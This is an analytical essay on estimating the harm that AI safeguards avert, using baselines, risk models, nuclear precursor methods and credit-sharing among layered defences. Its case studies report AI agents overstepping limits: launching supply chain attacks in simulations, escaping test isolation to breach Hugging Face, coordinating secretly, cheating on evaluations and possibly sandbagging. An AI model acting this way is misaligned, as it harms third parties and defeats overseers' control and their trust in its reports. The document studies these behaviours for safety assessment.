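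In the first row of the table, about 84 per cent of the sampled prompts failed even with no safeguards. A prompt succeeded only if the answer was at least half as detailed as the one an unguarded model would give. A developer that counted every blocked prompt of this kind as dangerous help denied would therefore overstate the total about sixfold.

These 2025 figures describe a system that Anthropic has since improved. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that a newer version refuses 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic, down from 0.38 per cent. Red-teamers found one serious weakness in the newer version, a rate of 0.005 per thousand queries, which implies about 200,000 queries. A checker should use results for the version running at the time of the alleged catastrophe.

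Developers can switch off a classifier more easily than refusal training, which is part of the model itself. A model tested without classifiers may therefore still refuse, and its score then understates what it can do. To account for this, OpenAI also calculates a score that counts refusals as correct answers. On one test of hands-on biological knowledge, GPT-6 Astra scored 63 per cent when refusals counted as failures and 90 per cent when they counted as successes. OpenAI's warning level for that test is 80 per cent, so the model exceeds it only if refusals count as successes. The true figure lies somewhere between the two scores, and a claimant should report both.

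In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published results that people may be tempted to read as a no-safeguard baseline. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that AISI put models in a simulated security exercise and watched for supply chain attacks, which plant harmful code in software that other people rely on. The classifiers that normally block such behaviour were switched off. GPT-6 Astra completed an attack against targets outside the exercise in 29.2 per cent of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent, and GPT-5.5 never did.

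These figures compare models that were all run without safeguards. Neither Help Net Security nor Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* mentions any runs with the classifiers on. AISI notes that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour, but that doesn't measure how well they work. To support a claim that its classifiers prevent such attacks, OpenAI would have to run the same simulations with the classifiers on and report how often the attacks still succeeded.

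Gooding does describe a comparison that varied a different safeguard, the wording of the instructions. In an earlier set of AISI simulations, Astra pursued attacks of this kind in 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent) when the instructions did not say whether it could use the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4 per cent) when they prohibited it. Anyone who credits classifiers has to decide whether the baseline includes such an instruction, because in these simulations the rate was 30 times as high without it.

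The simulations may also misrepresent what would happen in the real world. AISI calls simulation awareness the main limitation of its results, because a model that notices signs of a simulation may behave differently. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. A human supervisor might have said no, in which case the simulated rate is too high. The baseline could also look too low if Astra secretly underperformed on a test, and Gooding quotes OpenAI's admission that it would probably be unable to catch this reliably.

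How the testers set up a safeguards-off test can affect the result as much as the model does. In December 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra, with their safeguards disabled, had broken into a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that nobody was defending the network, one important security feature was off, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. These conditions make the models look more dangerous, but a larger budget or a human guide could have made them more successful. AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, and a claim about misuse needs that figure.

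AISI has found that raising the limit on computing power changes how capable a model appears, so the tests with and without the safeguard must have the same limit. It also found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so someone has to read the transcripts before trusting the success rate. The tests can be dangerous too. In one of them, with classifiers off and live internet access, GPT-5.6 Sol took two actions that nobody had authorised, according to OpenAI. The developer or institute should therefore isolate the test from real networks, even if this makes it less realistic.

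### A risk model, step by step

Tests show how much help a model gives, but an averted-harm claim concerns how much damage would have followed. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to estimate that damage from test results. It is written for developers who want to show that an assistant with safeguards adds little risk, and its example concerns novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks trying to cause a large-scale harm.

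The method starts with the risk when there is no AI assistant. Experts estimate the number of attempts a year (a), the average damage if one succeeds (D), and the chance of success after a given time, which Clymer and colleagues call the time-cost curve, p(t). They also estimate how long people persist before giving up, f(t). This is the actors' "willingness to pay", and the price is time. The yearly risk is then

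R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

which is the number of attempts, multiplied by the average damage and by the average chance of success.

The experts next use the results of capability tests to draw a second time-cost curve, for people who have the assistant without its safeguards. This curve is the no-safeguard baseline. To find the effect of the safeguards, a red team tries to get the guarded assistant to answer a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long this takes. A separate team estimates how much time attackers would lose replacing banned accounts, and the developer adds this to the recorded time.

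The last step moves the unguarded curve to the right by the time lost to the safeguards. If a novice makes Q requests a month, r requests would take r/Q months without safeguards. With safeguards, the same requests lead to the same chance of success but take r/Q + E(r) months, where E(r) is the time spent getting round the safeguards.

In this example with invented figures, ten novices make an attempt each year, and each success would kill 1,000 people on average. Getting around the safeguards takes as long as the rest of the work, which doubles the length of every project.

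| Time before giving up | Share of attempts | Chance of success, no assistant | Unguarded assistant | Guarded assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 60% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 6 months | 30% | 0.5% | 4% | 1% |
| 12 months | 10% | 2% | 10% | 4% |
| Average chance | | 0.41% | 2.8% | 0.82% |
| Expected deaths a year | | 41 | 280 | 82 |

A novice who works for six months with the guarded assistant gets as far as one who works for three months with the unguarded assistant, so the 1 per cent chance appears one row lower for the guarded assistant. The 0.2 per cent in the first row is the unguarded chance after six weeks. The averages weight each chance by the share of attempts. For the unguarded assistant, the average is 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8 per cent.

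Clymer and colleagues' model estimates the uplift that remains after the safeguards, here 82 − 41 = 41 deaths a year. A developer would compare that with the highest risk it is willing to accept. An averted-harm claim instead requires subtracting the guarded risk from the unguarded risk in the same table, which gives 280 − 82 = 198 deaths a year.

Anyone who reuses a safety case to support an averted-harm claim should watch for this difference, because an assumption that is cautious in a safety case can exaggerate the harm averted. When a developer is unsure how dangerous its unguarded model is, a careful safety case assumes the worst. Suppose the experts double every figure in the unguarded column as a precaution. The guarded figures double too, so the safety case becomes harder to make. But the harm averted also doubles, from 198 deaths a year to 396.

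The published formula for the risk with no assistant appears to use the unguarded curve. Taken literally, this would make the remaining uplift zero or negative for any safeguard, so a checker should instead use the curve for people without an assistant, as the paper's definitions require.

The formula can also underestimate the risk when safeguards are very strong. If they made every project take eight times as long, a novice with 12 months would make only six weeks' worth of progress, and the formula would give a 0.2 per cent chance of success. But the same novice would have a 2 per cent chance without any assistant, and would presumably stop using the assistant. If the chance of success is lower with the safeguarded assistant than with no assistant, the checker should use the no-assistant figure. Otherwise the model will count attacks that would have happened without AI as prevented by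 the safeguard.

Clymer and colleagues state six assumptions and admit that some are false. One is that the number of attempts stays the same. If an unguarded assistant led 15 people a year to try instead of 10, the unguarded risk in the example would be 420 deaths rather than 280. Another is that an assistant affects the risk only by saving time, which ignores that it might help someone think of a more damaging plan. They call their method a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", but argue that it is still generally better than no model.

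A checker can test which inputs matter by changing them one at a time. In the example, the harm averted depends heavily on how long the safeguards delay people. If someone publishes a jailbreak that works on every request, the delay disappears and the guarded column matches the unguarded one. In a simulation by Clymer and colleagues, which used illustrative figures, the risk crossed the developer's limit three months after such a jailbreak appeared. A claim that covers a whole year should therefore list the dates when the safeguards were working and count averted harm only for those dates.

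### Staggered rollouts, unguarded rivals and displacement

A developer that introduces a safeguard in one region before another can compare harm in the two regions in the meantime, rather than having to model what would have happened without the safeguard. It should choose the order at random, since otherwise it will probably start where misuse is worst. It should also record the rate of harm in both regions for some months beforehand, because the comparison is unreliable if the rates were already moving apart.

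The main confounder is displacement. Suppose scammers use an AI service to run 200 scams a month in each of two regions. The developer switches on a filter in the first region, and the next month scammers run 80 scams there and 290 in the second. Comparing the two regions that month gives an estimate of 210 scams prevented. But the total fell only from 400 to 370, so if the extra 90 scams in the second region came from scammers who had moved there, the filter prevented 30.

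The two readings differ sevenfold, and we can't tell from the totals alone which is right, since scams might have been rising everywhere. The developer can check whether the new accounts in the second region share payment details or devices with accounts that the filter blocked in the first. It can also set aside a third region that the scammers can't easily reach. If scams stay at 200 there, a general rise is unlikely, and the smaller figure is probably right.

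A rollout within one company can't detect users who leave for a competitor. In the risk model, suppose the novices in the example can turn to a rival assistant that has no safeguards but is weaker than the unguarded one, and that their chances of success with it are 0.5, 2 and 6 per cent in the three periods. These all exceed their chances with the guarded assistant, so those who want to cause harm will switch. Their average chance is then 1.5 per cent, which means 150 deaths a year instead of 82. The safeguards avert 130 deaths a year rather than 198. If the rival were as good as the unguarded assistant, the safeguards would avert none.

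Attackers' most likely alternatives are open-weight models. AISI found in 2026 that the leading open-weight models performed on cyber tasks about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. A developer can therefore assume that, for about half a year after a model's release, its safeguards denied cyber attackers help they could not easily get elsewhere. A claim that the same safeguards kept averting attacks for two years needs evidence that attackers did not switch to open-weight models.

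Comparing a guarded model with an open-weight one that has caught up raises two more problems. Nobody keeps central logs of how people use open-weight models, so misuse of them will be harder to find, which makes the safeguard look less useful than it is. An open-weight model may also have safeguards of its own. In October 2026, AISI reported that filtering dangerous material out of the training data was effective in open-weight protein models, though not necessarily after someone had trained the model further. A checker should find out what the open model's makers removed from its training data before treating it as the unguarded case.

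Displacement also applies to safeguards that restrict access to a specialised tool. In the same month, AISI tested whether coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. If agents can do this, withholding the tool delays people only for as long as the rebuilding takes. A claimant who relies on restricted access should run such a test and report how long the rebuilding took.

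### What the historical record can supply

For some harms, the only available evidence is how often they happened in the past. The evaluator defines the event, counts how many times it occurred, and divides by the number of years. For catastrophes, the count is usually so small that the estimate is very uncertain. If there was one event in 50 years, the best estimate is 2 per cent a year, but the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.05 to 11 per cent.

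The estimate also depends heavily on how the event is defined, as the Oregon poisoning showed. If there was a second, disputed event in those 50 years, counting it doubles the estimate to 4 per cent, so the claimant should settle the definition before looking at the list of events.

Catastrophes are too rare to give a reliable rate, so a checker can also count smaller events and estimate how often a small one becomes a large one. This assumes that the proportion stays the same, which is false if technology makes large attacks easier while small ones stay as common as before.

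Even a good base rate describes the world before the technology in question, which is the no-assistant column in the risk model. To get the no-safeguard baseline in the next column, the checker has to multiply the base rate by the uplift. With a base rate of 2 per cent a year and the trial's uplift of 1.42, the baseline would be 2.84 per cent a year, and a perfect safeguard would lower it by 0.84 percentage points. The base rate is uncertain by a factor of 200 and the uplift by a factor of three or four, so most of the total uncertainty comes from the base rate, and more uplift trials would do little to narrow it.

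A base rate is most useful as a check on the other methods. If a risk model implies five successful attacks a year without AI, but the record shows only one in 50 years, the model is wrong unless something has changed a great deal, and anyone defending the model should have to explain what changed.

### Who chooses the baseline, and what to report

In the risk model, three defensible choices give very different results.

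| How the baseline is set | Expected deaths a year without the safeguards | With them | Averted | Chance that a year with no successful attack was an averted one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' curves, no rival assistant | 280 | 82 | 198 | 18% |
| Experts' curves, weaker rival available | 280 | 150 | 130 | 12% |
| Trial's uplift of 1.42, perfect safeguards | 58 | 41 | 17 | 2% |

The third row multiplies the 41 deaths with no assistant by 1.42, on the assumption that the safeguards remove the whole increase. The last column uses the formula for averted harm given earlier. In the first row, for example, the chance of at least one success among ten independent attempts is 24.7 per cent without the safeguards and 7.9 per cent with them. The last column is therefore (0.247 − 0.079) / (1 − 0.079), or about 18 per cent.

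A developer free to choose the baseline would naturally prefer 198 deaths to 17, and could defend that choice without saying anything false. The developer should therefore supply the evidence but let others estimate the baseline. It can give its test results, logs and the number of accounts it has banned to at least two outside teams, which make separate estimates before seeing the developer's figure or each other's. It can correct factual errors afterwards, as long as it publishes the corrections and the teams' original estimates.

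The outside teams should be independent of the result as well as the company. Clymer and colleagues recommend that red-teamers earn more for breaking the safeguards and own no shares in the developer. A team estimating a baseline should be paid the same whatever it finds, because a team that earns more for a high figure would inflate the claim. Hong and colleagues' trial offers a workable way to accept industry money. One of its funders was the Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by AI companies. The forum had a seat on the advisory board and advised on the design but had no authority over it. An independent statistician assigned the participants to groups.

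When the estimates disagree, the checker should first find out whether they answer the same question. One team may have compared the guarded model with no AI, while another compared it with the same model unguarded, and both can be right. If the question is the same, the checker should look for signs that a method has failed. The trial's figure rests on models from mid-2025, so if newer models give more help, 17 deaths is too low. The checker might keep it in the range but mark it as a lower limit.

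It is more useful to report the range of the remaining figures, and the inputs that cause it, than to average them. The mean of 198, 130 and 17 is 115, which describes neither a world where attackers have a rival assistant nor one where AI helps novices only slightly. The range here depends on how much the unguarded assistant improves a novice's chances and whether novices can get help elsewhere, and someone could investigate both further.

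The checker can then see whether the conclusion depends on which end of the range is right. In the example, the chance that the safeguards averted an attack in a given quiet year is between 2 and 18 per cent, so the developer can't claim on this evidence that the safeguards averted one. If the range had run from 2 to 80 per cent, the checker would have to leave the claim open and say which input to measure next.

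## Estimate how close a stopped incident came to catastrophe

A yearly baseline describes everyone who might attempt an attack. A checker has more evidence about a single stopped incident, because some safeguards have already failed and investigators can find out which. A near miss is an event that could have led to serious harm but was stopped or died out first. Claimants usually describe near misses with words such as "almost". Nuclear regulators calculate a probability for them instead, and a checker can use much of their method for AI.

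### The nuclear regulator's method

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) runs the Accident Sequence Precursor programme. A precursor is an event that would have damaged the reactor core if more things had gone wrong. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the NRC set up the programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island, and published its first major report in 1982.

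Plants have to report certain failures to the NRC. As the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains, a contractor checks 100 to 200 of these reports a year against a list of warning signs, such as a loss of outside power, and sets aside about 85 per cent. For a report that needs a detailed analysis, analysts then do the following:

1. They establish what failed and enter those failures as facts in a computer model of the plant.
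2. They leave everything else in the model with its usual probability of failing, including equipment that worked on the day.
3. They calculate the probability that enough of the remaining equipment would also have failed to damage the core.
4. They adjust the result for repairs the crew could have made in time.

Analysts treat the failures in an incident as certain, but they still have to assign a probability of failure to the equipment that worked. Something works in every near miss, so if they treated the successes as certain too, the estimated risk would always be zero.

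The result is the conditional core damage probability, the chance of core damage given what had already gone wrong. When no incident occurs but inspectors find that a piece of safety equipment has been out of order, the NRC calculates how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted.

| Probability of core damage, or increase in it | NRC's term |
|---|---|
| At least 1 in 1,000,000 | Precursor |
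| At least 1 in 10,000 | Important precursor |
| At least 1 in 1,000 | Significant precursor, which the NRC reports to Congress |

In the late 1990s, the NRC (1999) aimed for no more than one significant precursor a year. As of July 2024, it had found none since 2002.

One of the significant precursors happened on 6 February 1996 at Catawba 2, a reactor in South Carolina. A transformer short-circuited during a storm and the plant lost its outside power. Both emergency diesel generators started, but one could not supply its circuit because a breaker failed to close. Operators closed the breaker two hours and 25 minutes later. The NRC put the probability of core damage at 1 in 500.

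The NRC's model includes many possible sequences, but a simplified example with invented figures shows the principle. The storm and the breaker failure count as certain, since they happened. If the other generator had a 2 per cent chance of stopping, and the crew then had a 10 per cent chance of not restoring power in time, the probability of core damage would be 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002.

By the NRC's standards this was a serious event, yet 499 out of 500 such events would end without core damage. Even at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1985, where operators mistakenly cut off the emergency water supply after the main supply had failed, the estimated chance of core damage was 1 in 100. The NRC's estimate for the 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama was much higher, at 39 per cent, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*.

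### An event tree for an AI incident

An event tree starts from an event that has happened and branches at each remaining barrier, depending on whether the barrier holds. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a company's test environment, and three barriers still protect the customers' data. A network monitor misses the agent with probability 0.2, access controls fail with probability 0.1, and the engineer on call fails to shut the agent down in time with probability 0.05. If these failures are independent, all three occur with probability 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.001.

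The 0.1 might come from tests on days when the monitor was working. If the access controls fail half the time once the monitor has failed, the result is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.005.

| Outcome after the escape | Barriers independent | Access controls fail half the time once the monitor has |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor stops the agent | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Monitor fails, access controls hold | 0.18 | 0.1 |
| Both fail, engineer stops the agent | 0.019 | 0.095 |
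| All three fail | 0.001 | 0.005 |

The tree includes no probability for the escape because the escape happened. After it, the customers had a 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 200 chance of losing their data. A company that wanted the incident to look minor might multiply the 1 in 1,000 by the 1 in 100 chance of such an escape and get 1 in 100,000, but that was the risk before the escape.

The NRC has decades of records on pumps and valves, but an AI developer has to measure its barriers itself, for example by running recorded attacks past the monitor and timing the engineers' responses in unannounced drills. The developer can also replay the incident, which the NRC cannot do with a reactor. If it has kept the model and the logs, it can rebuild the situation in an isolated copy, remove the barrier that stopped the agent, and let the agent continue. If none of 300 independent replays ends in harm, the upper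 limit on the probability of harm is 1 per cent by the rule of three. Since the model may recognise that it is in a copy, replays are better evidence about what the agent could do than about what it would have done.

### One cause, several failures

A common-cause failure happens when one cause disables several barriers at once. In the example, the monitor and the access controls might run on the same server or accept the same stolen password. The barriers would then fail together far more often than separate tests of each one suggest.

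The attacker's skill can have the same effect, even if the barriers share no equipment. Suppose one attacker in ten is skilled and gets past any barrier 90 per cent of the time, while the others do so 10 per cent of the time. Each barrier, tested separately, fails 18 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1). But half of the attackers that get past the first barrier are skilled, because each group contributes 9 of those 18 percentage points. The second barrier fails half the time against this group (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1). An incident in which safeguards have already failed is evidence that the remaining ones face a capable attacker.

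A rare shared fault can also add more to the probability of harm than everything else in the tree. If there is a 1 per cent chance that one fault disables all three barriers, the probability of harm rises from 0.001 to about 0.011. Halving each barrier's own failure rate would lower it only to about 0.010. The developer would do better to look for the shared fault by listing the machines, passwords, staff and AI models that each barrier depends on and checking for any that appear more than once.

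Barriers that weren't needed during the incident are worth testing soon afterwards. In an NRC example, a reactor shuts down normally without using one of its backup cooling systems. Twenty days later, that system fails a test, and engineers conclude that it would not have worked during the shutdown either. NRC analysts search a plant's other reports, going back up to a year, for failures that overlapped with an incident in this way.

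Event trees also miss routes to harm that nobody has thought of or modelled. The NRC finished adding earthquakes to its plant models only in December 2017, and as of 2024 most of the models still left out fires and floods inside the plant. Event trees for AI agents probably have worse gaps, because the agents can look for routes that their developers overlooked.

### What ended the incident

An averted-harm claim holds only if the incident was a close call and the named safeguard ended it. Incidents end in four main ways, and only one of them, a designed safeguard, can support the claim.

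| What ended the incident | Example | What the developer can claim |
|---|---|---|
| A designed safeguard | A monitor halts an agent that exceeds its permissions | The safeguard stopped the incident, and may have averted harm if the remaining barriers were weak |
| Chance | A weapon fails its test flight | Nothing about its safeguards |
| The victim | The company under attack cuts off the intruder's access | Nothing, although the victim may have a claim for its own safeguards |
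| The agent or attacker | An agent gets what it needs and stops | Nothing, unless the developer can show that training made the agent stop |

To tell design from chance, a checker can ask whether anyone had intended the safeguard for this purpose beforehand, and whether it would have worked the same way on another day. At Browns Ferry, workers saved the reactor with improvised repairs. The Union of Concerned Scientists points out that no rule required the warehouse to keep the spare parts they used, and that the plant did not test the substitute pumps as thoroughly as its safety equipment. The workers deserve credit, but the plant's owner could not have claimed that its safety systems had prevented a meltdown.

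Some cases are harder to classify. Suppose an agent breaks out of a test but halts an hour later because the developer had capped the run's computing budget to save money. The checker should count this as chance, because nobody chose the cap to contain an agent and next week's run might have a larger budget. If the developer then makes the cap a fixed safety rule, it becomes a designed safeguard for later incidents.

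### The Hugging Face intrusion

During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The incident is a useful case for the method because several barriers failed and OpenAI played at most a partial role in ending the intrusion.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing several models' hacking skills with some safeguards reduced. The models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet, and they compromised parts of OpenAI's research network as well as Hugging Face's systems. A research model that OpenAI used only internally was mainly responsible. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking for answers to ExploitGym, the test they were taking. But METR, which investigated with Redwood Research, later thought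 they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

The failures entered as facts should include those of OpenAI's isolation controls, its internal defences and some of Hugging Face's defences. The reduced safeguards should be entered too. The NRC counts equipment that is out of service for testing or maintenance even if nobody was at fault, because the plant is just as exposed.

OpenAI's monitoring also failed. The company missed or did not act on several signs of models breaking out of test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, an article on the company's findings, dates the start of the behaviour to May, more than two months before the break-in. A checker should therefore assess the whole period, not just the days of the attack, as the NRC does when it finds broken equipment. If a fault raises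 the daily probability of serious harm from 1 in a million to 11 in a million, it adds about 600 in a million, or 1 in 1,700, over 60 days. Counting only a three-day attack would give 30 in a million.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, five days before OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models were involved. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) draws on a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference. It reports that when OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials revoked, Hugging Face had already revoked them, so OpenAI's safeguards can't be credited with cutting off access.

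The revocation may not have ended the intrusion either. If the agents were last active well before it, they may have already finished, and the incident would belong in the last row of the table. A checker can settle this by comparing the two times in the logs. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. That caution may have limited the damage, but OpenAI could count it as a safeguard only if it showed that it had trained the agents to be cautious and that the training worked under these conditions.

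OpenAI comes close to an averted-harm claim in its technical report, where it maintains that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. If so, that is good evidence about a similar incident involving a public product, but it does not reduce the danger in July, when the agents were running under reduced safeguards. OpenAI would also have to show when the alert would have come and what would have followed. An alert before the agents reached the internet could have prevented the break-in, but one after they had entered Hugging Face could only have limited it.

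The intrusion was itself a harm, so it was a near miss only for something worse. The NRC similarly leaves Three Mile Island off its list of significant precursors because the core was actually damaged.

The incident could have become much worse if the agents had inserted harmful code into a popular model that other companies then downloaded and ran. This would have been possible only if the credentials let them change files, not just read them. The agents would also have needed a reason to tamper, Hugging Face and its users would have had to miss the change, and the code would have had to reach systems where it could do great damage. If a checker thinks there is at most a 5 per cent chance that agents chasing a test score would have tampered with a model, even by accident, then the checker's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by this route cannot exceed 5 per cent either.

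A complete estimate needs to include other routes, since Axios also reports that the agents accessed other outside companies' environments. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the agents also coordinated on a secret message board. An event tree that treated each agent separately would have understated the danger, because one agent's discovery could help the others past the next barrier.

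### The Chinese ship

In the second case, an AI system helped cause the danger and people stopped it. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported in CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that an intelligence report circulated through the American military that spring, during the war with Iran, saying that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military began planning a response.

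Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* summarises the rest of CNN's account. An analyst at a special operations command used a chatbot to interpret information about the ship's cargo, and it drew the wrong conclusion from a mix of public and secret material. The analyst then used AI again to put the findings into the standard format, and officials treated the result as ordinary intelligence. Military aircraft were already in the air when a closer look at the report revealed the mistake.

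None of this has independent confirmation. CNN relied on four anonymous sources, only two of whom described armed personnel preparing to board. NDTV's *How A Faulty AI Report "Almost Started A War" Between US, China*, The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, and Feng's (2026) *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, published in China's state-run Global Times, all attribute the story to CNN, so they add no evidence for it. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment, which neither confirms nor refutes the account. Reporting from a second outlet with its own sources, the withdrawn intelligence report, or the order to stand down would help verify the account.

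If CNN's account is right, a late review stopped the operation, but it isn't clear whether that review was a designed safeguard. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* notes that there is no information on which checks the report went through before it reached the people preparing the operation. If the rules required somebody to trace the evidence before any boarding, the review was a safeguard and could support a claim that safeguards averted a catastrophe. If an officer just happened to become suspicious, a different officer might have let the operation continue.

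The approvals before that review show how a common cause can lead several people to make the same mistake. Suppose three commanders each have a 10 per cent chance of accepting a false report. If they judged it independently, all three would accept it only once in 1,000 times. But if they all rely on the same document, which looks like any other intelligence report, the second and third approvals add little protection, and the chance stays close to 10 per cent.

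### How near misses get exaggerated

One of CNN's sources said the false report "almost started a war", which assumes the worst outcome at every step after the boarding. Suppose, with invented figures, that without the late review the boarding had a 90 per cent chance of going ahead. Suppose also that the boarding then had a 10 per cent chance of causing deaths, that China had a 10 per cent chance of answering those deaths with force, and that the fighting had a 20 per cent chance of growing into a war. The probability of war is then 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0018, or about 1 in 560. Doubling each of the last three probabilities raises it to about 1 in 70.

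On these figures, the review probably prevented an armed boarding, which would almost certainly have caused a serious diplomatic incident, according to The Maritime Executive. It probably did not prevent a war, but a 1 in 560 chance of war between nuclear powers is still a very large risk. A claimant should name the likely harm first, then give the probability of the less likely one.

A developer can also exaggerate its number of near misses by counting every alarm as one. Since 1988, the NRC has excluded reactor shutdowns in which no safety equipment failed from its count of accident precursors. The AI equivalent of such a shutdown is a blocked question that was harmless, like the earlier one about a fictional empire. Even with this exclusion, the NRC counted 149 precursors in one ten-year period, so the number of near misses alone is weak evidence of how close any of them came to catastrophe.

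A developer can add up the probabilities of catastrophe instead. Suppose it reports 1,000 near misses in a year. In 990 of them, the chance of catastrophe was 1 in 10 million, in nine it was 1 in 10,000, and in one it was 1 in 200. The total is about 0.006 expected catastrophes, and more than four fifths of that comes from the worst incident, so a checker with limited time should investigate that one.

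The opposite mistake is to treat a barrier as reliable because it held. If all we know about a barrier is that it held in its only attempt, the formula used earlier for safe model releases gives an expected chance of 2/3 that it holds next time. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it fails at most 5 per cent of the time, it would have to hold 59 times in a row, because a barrier that fails 5 per cent of the time has only a 4.8 per cent chance of holding that many times in a row.

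Those 60 attempts have to include every incident that reached the barrier, not just the ones people heard about because the barrier stopped them. CNN's sources also said that similar AI errors had happened in the military before. Anyone who wants to rely on a late review to catch the next false report should find out how many of those errors reached a review and how many got past it.

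## Divide the credit among several safeguards

More than one safeguard may be able to stop the same attacker. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for help making a dangerous virus and the developer's classifier blocks the request. If the classifier had failed, the staff who monitor accounts would have banned the user the next day, before the user learned anything useful.

The usual way to credit a safeguard is the but-for test, which a safeguard passes if the harm would have occurred without it. If a classifier and monitoring staff together stopped a user, but either would have been enough alone, neither passes the test, because the other would still have prevented the harm.

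### The fielder and the wall

In *Causation as Influence*, the philosopher David Lewis (2004) calls this redundant causation. Either of two potential causes would have been enough without the other, so the effect depends on neither. He discusses Michael McDermott's example of a fielder who catches a ball heading for a window, when a high, thick wall stands between the fielder and the window. The question is whether the catch saved the window.

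We can say that the fielder saved the window, because the fielder and the wall protected it between them and the ball never reached the wall. We can also say that the fielder didn't save it, because the wall would have kept it safe whatever the fielder did. Lewis thinks either answer is legitimate.

The philosopher John Collins noticed that whether people credit a catch with saving a window varies with the backup. According to *Of Humean Bondage* (Hitchcock, 2003), people readily credit the catch if the backup is a second fielder, less readily if it is a wall, and less readily still if the window is on the moon, where the ball could never have reached it. Collins and Lewis conclude that the answer depends on how far-fetched it is to imagine the backup failing.

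A checker can replace that intuition with a probability. If account monitoring misses half of all attempts, like a second fielder who drops half the catches, there was a 50 per cent chance that the classifier's block was necessary. If monitoring almost never fails, like the wall, the block almost certainly made no difference to the outcome.

Schaffer argues in *Overdetermining Causes* that when two rocks hit a window at once, each throw is a cause of its breaking. On that view, a developer could call its classifier a cause of the attack's failure even if monitoring would also have stopped the attack. But the developer still couldn't say that the attack would have succeeded without the classifier, which is what an averted-harm claim requires.

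### A hundred attempts and three layers

In this invented example, 100 people try to use a chatbot to make a dangerous virus. The developer's classifier stops 90 per cent of such attempts, its account monitoring stops 50 per cent, and DNA companies stop 80 per cent by screening orders. The layers work independently of one another.

The three layers' miss rates multiply, as they do for the independent barriers in the event tree. The combined miss rate is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.01, so together the layers stop 99 of the 100 attempts. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that everyone recommends defence in depth, the practice of stacking several protections, but "nobody says what a layer is worth". To work out a layer's worth, a checker can sort the attempts by which layers would have stopped them.

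| Layers that would have stopped the attempt | Attempts out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Classifier only | 9 |
| Monitoring only | 1 |
| DNA screening only | 4 |
| Classifier and monitoring | 9 |
| Classifier and DNA screening | 36 |
| Monitoring and DNA screening | 4 |
| All three | 36 |
| None | 1 |

The 9 in the first row, for example, comes from 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2, the chance that the classifier catches an attempt and the other two miss it.

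The simplest way to credit a layer is by its stand-alone rate, the number of attempts it would have stopped by itself. The classifier's rate is 90, the sum of the four rows in which it appears. The other two layers have rates of 50 and 80, so the three rates add up to 220, more than twice the number of attempts.

The but-for test credits each layer with its removal loss, the number of extra attempts that would succeed if only that layer were missing. The removal loss is 9 for the classifier, 1 for monitoring and 4 for DNA screening. These add up to 14, so the test credits no layer with the other 85 stopped attempts, each of which at least two layers would have stopped.

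The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, divides all 99 stopped attempts among the layers. What a layer adds depends on which layers are already in place, so the Shapley value averages its contribution over every order in which the layers could be introduced. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) sets out the formal definition, in which a function v gives the total that any set of players achieves, and the marginal contribution of player i to a set S is v(S with i) − v(S). Here the players are the layers and v is the number of attempts they stop. The classifier's value is its average contribution over the six possible orders.

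| Order of introduction | Stopped before the classifier | Stopped with it | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, monitoring, screening | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Classifier, screening, monitoring | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Monitoring, classifier, screening | 50 | 95 | 45 |
| Screening, classifier, monitoring | 80 | 98 | 18 |
| Monitoring, screening, classifier | 90 | 99 | 9 |
| Screening, monitoring, classifier | 90 | 99 | 9 |

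The additions sum to 261, and 261 / 6 = 43.5. The same procedure gives 19.5 for monitoring and 36 for DNA screening, and the three values add up to 99.

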